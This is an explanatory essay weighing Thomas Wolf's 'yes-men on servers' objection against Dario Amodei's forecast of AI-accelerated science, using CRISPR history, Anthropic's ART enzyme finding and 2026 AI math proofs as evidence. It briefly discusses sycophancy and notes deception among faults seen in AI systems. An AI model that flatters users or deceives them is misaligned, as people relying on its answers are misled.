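# Thomas Wolf and Dario Amodei on whether AI will produce revolutionary science

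## What the two essays say and where they disagree

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied in March 2025 with *The Einstein AI model*. He argued that the methods then in use produce models that resemble very good students, and that such students rarely make scientific revolutions.

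Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before AI. Wolf took a doctorate in statistical and quantum physics in Paris, then practised patent law before turning to machine learning, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Thom Wolf*. He is now chief science officer of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. In September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion.

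Both men have in mind large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a check.

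The dispute also depends on the idea of a paradigm shift, which Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, set out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science". They share a paradigm, meaning a body of assumptions, model solutions and accepted questions, and they solve puzzles within it, such as working out a planet's orbit more exactly. Now and then, results that do not fit pile up and scientists adopt a different paradigm. This shift changes the questions they ask as well as the answers they accept. Wolf uses the phrase "paradigm shift" loosely and without mentioning Kuhn. He estimates that paradigm shifts come once or twice a year and usually win Nobel Prizes, whereas Kuhn's best-known cases, such as the move from an earth-centred to a sun-centred astronomy, are far rarer.

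### Amodei's prediction

The prediction is conditional on what Amodei calls powerful AI. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated his definition in full. Powerful AI is a model, probably similar in form to today's language models though perhaps with a different design or training, that has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, for example, or write a difficult codebase from scratch.
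- It can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and work alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
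- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he uses "intelligence" to mean a general problem-solving ability that includes creativity. He describes the AI he has in mind as a virtual biologist that invents methods and directs experiments as the head of a laboratory would, and he complains that people keep mistaking it for a tool that analyses data.

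Amodei thinks that a tiny number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are techniques for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. He argues that such discoveries could come ten times as often or more if there were many more talented, creative researchers. He calls this a claim about returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when more or better thinking is applied to it and nothing else changes. Powerful AI would supply that thinking, he argues, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

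Amodei does not expect a hundredfold gain, because cells take time to grow and some discoveries have to wait for others. He makes the tenfold claim only for biology, medicine and neuroscience. He says he is less confident about economic development, because human institutions limit what intelligence can do there.

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's prediction begin when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and in January 2026 said it was possibly one to two years away but could be considerably further off. If it takes one to two years, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038. Nobody can judge the prediction yet, and an ordinary year for medicine in 2026 would count against it only if a system that met the whole definition of powerful AI already existed. Wolf challenged the prediction's premises, which can be assessed now.

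### Wolf's objection

Amodei's essay amazed Wolf at first, but when he reread it a few days later, much of it seemed to him like wishful thinking. If developers just continue on current trends, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's geniuses.

Wolf argues from his own life. He had always had top marks, went to the leading French engineering school, and won a place at MIT for a doctorate. He could see where a lecturer was heading and guess the exam questions. Then he became a researcher and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre one. He could not come up with ideas that weren't already in books, except for useless variations on known theories, and he found it very hard to doubt what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the reason he was no Einstein.

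Wolf concludes from this that a genius is not a scaled-up good student, and that extrapolating from an average pupil through a top-10% pupil would never lead to a Newton. He says the missing skill is asking the right question and challenging what one has been taught, as Copernicus did when he proposed, against nearly everything written up to then, that the earth goes round the sun.

Wolf cites three people who he says struggled during their studies, but they support his argument less than he needs. Einstein did fail his first attempt at the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic now called ETH, because of his marks in the general subjects. But he took it in 1895 at sixteen, about two years younger than was usual, and did very well in mathematics and physics. He got in after a year at a Swiss secondary school. Barbara McClintock, whom Wolf cites for the criticism of her "weird thinking",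 had a doctorate from Cornell by her mid-twenties. The resistance came decades later from colleagues, over her finding that genes can move around on chromosomes, which won her the Nobel Prize in 1983. Thomas Edison's teacher supposedly called him "addled", but the story goes back to Edison's own recollections, and he was an inventor with very little schooling. McClintock, and Einstein in the subjects that mattered, look like excellent students who could also question what they had learned. Wolf's own case does show that being good at exams is not enough, but these examples give little support to his stronger suggestion that it gets in the way.

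Wolf extends his argument from students to machines by comparing AI tests to exams. Developers measure progress with very hard questions that have definite, known answers, and Wolf points out that he used to excel at this kind of exam. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could do what he could not. This seems right, but because these tests don't require a model to come up with new questions, they also can't show that it is unable to.

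Wolf's evidence was that language models hold something like all of humanity's written knowledge, yet had produced no new knowledge by connecting facts that nobody had connected. He called what they do "manifold filling". If everything people know were points scattered over a smooth surface, which is roughly what a manifold is, the models would fill in the gaps between the points but never leave the surface. His claim about the models' results is now out of date. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, along with a run of other new results. According to the same article, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, which is the part of the work Wolf cares about most.

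Wolf attributes this deficiency to training. Companies want helpful assistants, so they reward compliance and get "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". He does not expect scientific revolutions from models until somebody finds a way to reward them for questioning what they know and proposing ideas that go against their training data. He would start by changing the tests to measure, for example, whether a model can make a general proposal from a tiny hint or ask a question that opens a new line of research.

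Wolf added a second explanation in June 2025, in an interview with Fortune. "Models are just trying to predict the most likely thing," he told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, whereas in nearly every big case of discovery or art people want the most interesting thing. This confuses how likely a sentence is to come next with how likely the idea in it is to be true. A model estimates how probable the next word is given all the words before it, so a sentence stating an outlandish theory can be very probable in a text that has been leading up to that theory. Later training also pulls a model away from plain prediction, because it rewards answers that work. A program that checks proofs, for example, will accept a bizarre proof as readily as a dull one if it is valid. Somebody still has to pick the theorem, and Wolf was blunter about this in the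 interview than in the essay: "In science, asking the question is the hard part, it's not finding the answer."

### Two kinds of yes-man

"Yes-man" covers both sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, and deference to the textbook. Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* (2025) reports that Wolf described these as separate problems in October 2025. He said that chatbots tend to side with whoever is prompting them, and that the underlying models predict the likeliest next word, while a scientist looks for something that is "surprisingly unlikely, but actually is true".

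Sycophancy and deference to the textbook can even have opposite effects. If Copernicus told a chatbot trained on the astronomy of 1540 that the earth moves round the sun, a sycophantic model would agree with him, while a model that defers to the textbook would correct him. Training out only the sycophancy would therefore make the model correct him more often, even though he is right.

Amodei and Wolf both see sycophancy as a problem. Amodei lists it with laziness and deception among the faults seen in AI systems over the last few years. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, recorded in late summer 2025, Wolf called it one of the big open questions in AI, because a good researcher disagrees with a lot of people and has to be extremely opinionated. But agreeableness towards users is mostly a matter of manners, and developers can measure it and train against it.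 Deference to textbooks is harder to correct, because textbooks are nearly always right and a model that doubted everything it had read would be useless.

### What they actually disagree about

Wolf and Amodei disagree less than it first appears, partly because Wolf misquoted Amodei. He has Amodei promising "a country of Einsteins sitting in a data center" within a year or two, and after that all the scientific discoveries of the century in 5 to 10 years. Amodei wrote "geniuses", hedged the date, and limited the 5-to-10-year prediction to the life sciences. Siegler's *Artificial Iconoclasts* repeated the Einstein phrase as Amodei's own. Wolf later misremembered the essay in the Fortune interview, where he recalled a promise that AI would bring peace into the world. Amodei actually says he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace.

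The change of word matters because "Einsteins" suggests physics and a lone thinker who overturns common sense, while the discoveries on which Amodei builds his case are mostly laboratory techniques. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's remark that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". Someone might invent a very powerful technique by combining published findings without doubting any of them. If so, Wolf's straight-A student could do a fair amount of the work that Amodei's case requires.

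Wolf and Amodei agree that a few discoveries account for most scientific progress, and Wolf acknowledges this agreement. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Wolf attributes most progress in science generally to one or two paradigm shifts a year and calls the rest "mostly noise". He also grants that AI can speed up this other work. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he described models as assistants that could multiply the number of predictions a researcher makes by ten, a hundred or a thousand, once a human has decided what is worth studying.

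It is worth putting numbers on that concession. What follows is an illustration, with made-up shares, and neither man offers it. Let *b* be the share of progress that comes from breakthroughs, and suppose that AI makes everything else go ten times as fast and leaves breakthroughs alone. If the two kinds of progress simply add up, the overall speed, as a multiple of today's, is

*b* + 10 × (1 − *b*).

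If *b* is one half, the speedup is 5.5, so ten years of such progress would be worth 55 years at the old rate. If *b* is nine tenths, the speedup is 1.9, and ten years would be worth 19. So at one half, even Wolf's yes-men would just about reach the bottom of Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years.

This calculation overstates what the yes-men could contribute, because it lets routine work race ahead with no new breakthroughs to work on. Amodei himself thinks that most of the rest of biology follows from the big discoveries. If breakthroughs and routine work have to stay in proportion, the time needed for a given amount of progress falls to *b* + (1 − *b*)/10 of what it was, and the speed-up is only about 1.8 times when *b* is one half and 1.1 times when *b* is nine tenths. In both calculations, the more the breakthroughs matter, the less it helps to accelerate everything else. Since both men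 accept that breakthroughs matter a great deal, Wolf's question of whether AI can produce them too is decisive for Amodei's forecast.

Amodei's answer is nearly true by definition if it is read as a conditional. If AI becomes the geniuses he describes, it will make discoveries, because he defines them as creative (how fast is a separate matter). Wolf does not really dispute this. He disputes whether current trends lead to anything that fits the definition, and many researchers shared his doubt when he wrote. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that learns as well as a human or better.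 That was in early 2025, before the results of 2026, so their predictions should not carry much weight now.

Wolf and Amodei disagree less about architecture and training than their slogans suggest. Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for a different architecture and different training from today's models. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Wolf expected that a model with real scientific taste would still rest on deep learning and language models, though it might need other ways of training. They differ over how much has to change, and whether the normal work of building bigger and better models will bring that change.

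Amodei thinks AI will produce revolutionary science. In his January 2026 essay, he points to the scaling laws, which describe how AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He also notes that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next models. The essay's opening, where he restates the definition and the timing, does not mention Wolf or his objection. But Amodei writes that the improvement covers "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure", and Wolf's objection was that nobody measures the skill he lacked as a young physicist. Steady improvement in the measured skills is weak evidence about that one.

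In a July 2026 talk, *Training Frontier Models to Out-Think Hackers*, Rolls and Wolf (2026) described a security exercise in which leading models searched a system very widely but failed to make the one logical leap that mattered. This somewhat supports Wolf's view of the models available that summer, but the exercise had a known solution, so it tested them the way an exam does.

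## CRISPR, the example both men use

Amodei and Wolf agree that a few breakthroughs matter most, and both cite CRISPR as an example. Many bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes.

The name stands for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats". In the bacterium's DNA, the same short sequence appears many times, with a different stretch of DNA, called a spacer, between each pair of repeats. The spacers come from viruses. A bacterium that survives an infection can cut out a piece of the virus's DNA and insert it among the repeats. The cell copies the repeats and spacers into RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and chops the RNA into short guides with one spacer each. The neighbouring *cas* genes supply proteins that carry the guides. If the virus returns, a guide pairs with the matching viral DNA and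 the protein destroys it. Most news about CRISPR concerns gene editing, and the biotechnology magazine GEN remarks that its role in bacterial defence is easy to forget.

To edit a gene, a researcher makes a guide that matches about 20 letters of it and puts the guide into a cell along with Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA where the guide matches. The cell then repairs the break, often badly enough to disable the gene, or copies in a new sequence if the researcher has supplied one.

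### The gap of 25 years

Amodei writes that people had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it for gene editing. He argues from this delay that smarter scientists, better at connecting what biologists already knew, could have got there much sooner. Wolf tells nearly the same story but draws a different lesson. He writes that everybody thought of CRISPR as an immune system until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier asked whether it could do something else, and he counts that sort of question as a paradigm shift.

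Both men make the same mistake about the history. Biologists had seen the CRISPR repeats by the 1980s, but nobody knew what they were for.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka report strange repeats beside a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. They don't know what the repeats do. |
| 2002 | Ruud Jansen and colleagues describe the *cas* genes beside the repeats and use the name CRISPR. Another group finds that cells copy the repeats into short RNAs. |
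| 2005 | Three groups report that spacers match the DNA of viruses and other invaders. One of them, led by Francisco Mojica in Alicante, proposes an immune role. |
| 2007 | Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues, working for the food company Danisco, show that new spacers make a yoghurt bacterium resistant to a virus. |
| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that CRISPR targets DNA, and point out that this could make it a useful tool. |
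| 2012 | Doudna, Charpentier and colleagues show in a test tube that Cas9 will cut DNA wherever a researcher directs it. |

Eighteen of the 25 years passed before anyone published the idea that CRISPR was an immune system, and another two passed before anyone demonstrated it. The suggestion that CRISPR might make a good tool came about a year after the demonstration, and programmable cutting came five years after it.

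This weakens Amodei's inference but doesn't refute it. CRISPR is fair evidence that a discovery could have come several years earlier, though poor evidence that people overlooked one for 25 years. Part of the 18-year wait was unavoidable, because nobody could match spacers to viruses until enough viruses and bacteria had been sequenced, and the first complete bacterial genome was published only in 1995. Once the sequences were in public databases, the discovery was a matter of comparing them and thinking about the result. Mojica did this in 2003, and several journals rejected the paper before one published it in 2005. A large number of AI systems reading DNA databases could well have saved some of those years. They would have saved less of the last five, when biologists had to establish in the laboratory which protein cuts the DNA and which RNAs it needs.

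The timeline is a bigger problem for Wolf. The new use came quickly because biologists already wanted it. They had been building proteins to cut DNA at chosen places since the 1990s, but each new target needed a new protein, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius independently showed programmable cutting in the same year as Doudna and Charpentier. The work was a far better answer to a question the field was already asking, and Wolf says that answering such questions is what excellent students do. Mojica would have been a better example for him. In 1995 Mojica had guessed that the repeats help a cell share out its DNA when it divides. He later gave up this theory and proposed that bacteria remember past infections, which few biologists thought they could do.

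### Why tenfold, and why not a hundredfold

CRISPR is only one of Amodei's reasons for thinking that powerful AI could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold. He also observes that a tiny number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, and concludes that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. This pattern is some evidence for his view, but a famous discovery also brings a scientist more money and better students, which make the next discovery easier.

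Amodei adds that successful projects are often scrappy, or afterthoughts that nobody funded heavily, so ingenuity seems to matter more than resources. CRISPR fits this well, since Danisco was trying to protect its yoghurt cultures. He also says that promising work often waits years for the scientific community to support it, citing mRNA vaccines. This fits his argument less well, because it suggests a shortage of willing reviewers and funders, which more intelligence would not obviously fix. An AI system may still help, because it can keep working on an unfashionable idea without a grant or a career to protect.

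The tenfold figure depends most on Amodei's belief that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them all at once. He thinks there may be hundreds left to make. He offers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. It did much better than decades of careful physical modelling, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool. He calls the tenfold figure a guess and does not derive it from anything.

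Amodei then lists what would hold even a very intelligent system back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades.
- **Missing data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements but few that isolate the effect they care about. Amodei says this of the protein data he once collected himself.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that an enormous increase in computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead.
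- **Human and legal constraints**, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical law**, which nobody can get round.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits in time, for example by inventing experiments in a dish that replace tests in animals.

The first item explains why he expects 100 years of progress in 10 years but not in 1. If a discovery needs *n* rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the one before, and each round takes a time *L*, then it takes at least

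*n* × *L*,

however many researchers there are. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a discovery needs three rounds in mice of a year each. A country of geniuses could run a thousand such projects side by side and have a thousand results after three years, but it would have none after one. This is why Amodei can say that he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years and very sceptical of 100 years in 1. Better choice of experiments would reduce *n*, and faster methods would reduce *L*, but he thinks some of the delay is unavoidable.

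### Slow institutions and slow experiments

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that institutions will slow progress more than this. In his view, when intelligence becomes cheap, progress is limited by the slowest remaining steps, which involve regulators, hospitals, committees and people who would rather not change. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. That figure covers the whole economy, and Amodei is less confident about that too. In a footnote, Amodei names Cowen as a careful thinker who has raised the worry that smarter-than-human intelligence would add very little, though he doubts that Cowen fully believes it.

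Amodei's answer, for medicine, is that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics bear him out. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about

16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group, where *δ* is the average difference the drug makes and *σ* measures how much patients vary. A drug with three times the effect therefore needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which by his count won approval in nine months and arguably should have done so in two. He thinks AI-designed drugs could take about a year each from start to finish, with time for a few tries within the decade.

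The vaccines are a special case, though. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people and based their main result on 170 cases of Covid, which accumulated within months because the virus was spreading so widely. A trial of an equally effective drug for preventing Alzheimer's disease could still take years, because enough untreated people would have to fall ill first. Amodei admits this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes that better animal models, cell models or simulations will shorten the wait. His timetable looks reasonable for treating people who are already ill, but doubtful for preventing diseases that develop slowly.

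Experiments may be a tighter bottleneck than regulators. For a single project to go ten times as fast, the waiting that AI cannot shorten must make up no more than a tenth of the time the project takes today, which is hard to believe for any project that involves mice. Most of the tenfold gain would have to come from running more projects at once. That requires more benches, animals and technicians, which datacenters don't provide. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether Amodei is right that the best projects are scrappy, because the world can afford ten times as many projects if they are cheap.

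### The enzyme system that Claude's agents found

In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a research group to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries of this kind, and built a laboratory for it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, reports the group's first result and links to the biology section of Amodei's essay.

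People chose the question Claude investigated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the team gave Claude one task, which was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them against viruses, so this was a sensible place to look.

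Claude's agents, copies of the model that each work through a task alone, did the rest of the search. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as needed. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they gathered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The interesting find came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers about them.

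Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It is found in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, with no *cas* genes nearby. Human scientists did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data that others had already published on one phage, these made up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the phage presumably uses them. But the team has not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

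Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the technical report gives them a larger part. The search ran without human intervention, but in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". In Amodei's words, Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

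### The Copenhagen objection

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team made the discovery first. The team found the enzymes in 2022, in phages with unusually large genomes, and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but has not published the work. According to Bot Mutiny, Mestre told The New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Its members had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what they shared.

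Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", but according to Recul he does not claim Anthropic took his work deliberately and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on a good deal of existing knowledge and human direction.

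No public evidence contradicts Anthropic's denial, and outsiders cannot compare ART with Mestre's unpublished work. If the denial and Mestre's account of the overlap are both right, a general-purpose model with a short brief found in less than a day something that specialists had found over several years of research. That would be good evidence for Amodei's claim about speed. It would also mean that people who knew the field could find the pattern, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems".

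Other biologists object to the word "discovery" regardless of who came first. One of them, Lucas Harrington, argued in a widely shared post that an odd arrangement of genes and repeats is usually easy to spot, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, also argues in the agents' favor that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and that it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it.

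The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in 2002, when biologists had found the repeats, the neighbouring genes and the short RNAs but had no idea what they were for. The agents reached that point far faster, but they had modern databases and could use CRISPR as a model of what to look for. ART's purpose may be hard to guess from its genetic layout. Some bacteria defend themselves with another kind of reverse transcriptase. GEN reports that Sam Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University investigated one and found that it builds an entirely new gene, which stops the infected cell from growing.

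### Proteins made to order

AI models have also designed new proteins, and here people define the question even more narrowly. Many drugs work by binding to a target, and a typical task is to design a protein that will bind to a given one. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that an Anthropic model's designs for one target, a protein called RBX1, bound 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in a previous competition.

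A success rate like that is useful to a laboratory that can test dozens of designs and needs only a few to work. According to eWeek, another Anthropic model produced 12 designs that can bind the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, an inflammatory protein that drugs such as Humira block.

These are impressive answers to questions biologists had already asked, and a binding test soon shows whether an answer is right. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly fast, such as mathematics. ART has no such test, because nobody yet knows what it would mean for the system to work.

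### Finding a system and finding a use for it

The agents that found ART did more than Wolf's obedient student would. Nobody told them to look for repeats, and one of them noticed something odd and followed it up. But Ishino's group also noticed an oddity in 1987, and no AI system has yet worked out ART's function and turned it into a tool, as researchers later did with CRISPR.

Even if ART became a successful gene-editing tool, that would be little evidence of whether AI can see a new use for something. Amodei raised the possibility of gene editing when he announced the find, and since 2012 biologists have considered that use for almost every system that looks like CRISPR. To make the leap Wolf has in mind, an AI would have to propose a use that nobody was looking for. Amodei's forecast depends less on such leaps than on a supply of good tools, which requires people or AI models to work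 out what each new biological system does, a process that took 20 years for CRISPR.

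## Mathematics: solving old problems and posing new ones

AI has gone further in mathematics than in biology, partly because a computer can check a proof without the wait for cells to grow that slows biology experiments. Wolf partly anticipated this in a postscript to his March 2025 essay, where he wrote that AI models would soon produce at least one formal proof that people would find much more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He didn't think such a proof would be a paradigm shift, and he said the same of "move 37", which many people were citing as evidence that AI had already reached Einstein's level.

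AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Move 37 in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake, and DeepMind put the chance of a human choosing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Wolf still considers the move a straight-A student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. He thinks the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent a game as good as Go. In mathematics, he suggests, it might be to find a connection between unrelated fields and propose a new area of research based on it. He notes that such work typically wins Fields Medals, so nearly all human mathematicians fail to meet his standard too.

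The two tests that Wolf criticised, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, don't measure anything like this. The first has 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects, and the second has several hundred original mathematics problems, all with definite answers. The best models got under 10% right on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out in January 2025, and under 2% on FrontierMath when it came out in November 2024. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 40% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. Those scores are a year old and have presumably risen, but they matter less now because AI has since solved problems that had no known answer.

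### What AI proved in 2026

A mathematician can answer an existing question, invent a new method to answer it, or pose a question that opens a new field. Wolf's standard for revolutionary science is the third. The table lists some problems that AI systems settled in 2026, alone or with a mathematician guiding them.

| Problem | Where it came from | What AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | False (May) |
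| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | False (July) |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot, 2002 | True (October) |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | False (October) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True (November) |
| VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s | True (November) |

Erdős's problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one centimetre apart among *n* points on a flat sheet. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any *ε* above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+*ε*) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed *ε*, however large *n* gets.

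Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a real conceptual advance, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*. He says the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not simply search by brute force. But the model built on ideas already in the literature, and he does not compare its work to Einstein's leaps.

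Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, was less impressed in May. He suggested that the result might be a rare one, since it was a counterexample and the mathematics it needed was known. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) took this back in September, after OpenAI had solved ten more problems and then a famous one about fluid flow. He now suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. If he is even roughly right, building on the literature is no reason to discount the Erdős result. Wolf said in 2025 that models had never made new knowledge by connecting existing facts, and building on the literature can fairly be described that way, though how unrelated the facts were beforehand is a matter of degree.

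The Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of a new method. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because a correct guess for one value determines the rest. Khot conjectured that the puzzles become intractable once a few rules may fail. Under the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm could then even distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold together from one in which almost none can. If he is right, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many practical optimisation problems.

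Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a redundant way of writing a solution so that a checker can catch a false one by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's proof on the night it came out. Her husband published her text messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones specialists use. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and still thinks that a more natural proof may exist. These are first impressions, but few people are better placed to judge whether the method is new.

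The proof was one of 372 solutions to open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. On 4 November, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP, the most famous question in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nineteen days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Fortnow may still be right about P versus NP itself, which remains open.

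The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, you would expect about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The true count differs by only about 38,000. The hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that several independent checkers accepted it.

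Wolf had expected elegance, and this proof is nearly the opposite. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" when it passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

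Alpöge directed much of the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. That is close to Wolf's own standard. Either the proof contains something of the kind or Tao was wrong about what the problem required, and nobody will know which until people understand the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects this to take years.

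### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Wolf wanted a machine that would ask, "What if everyone is wrong about this?" The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks like the closest match, because AI overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years.

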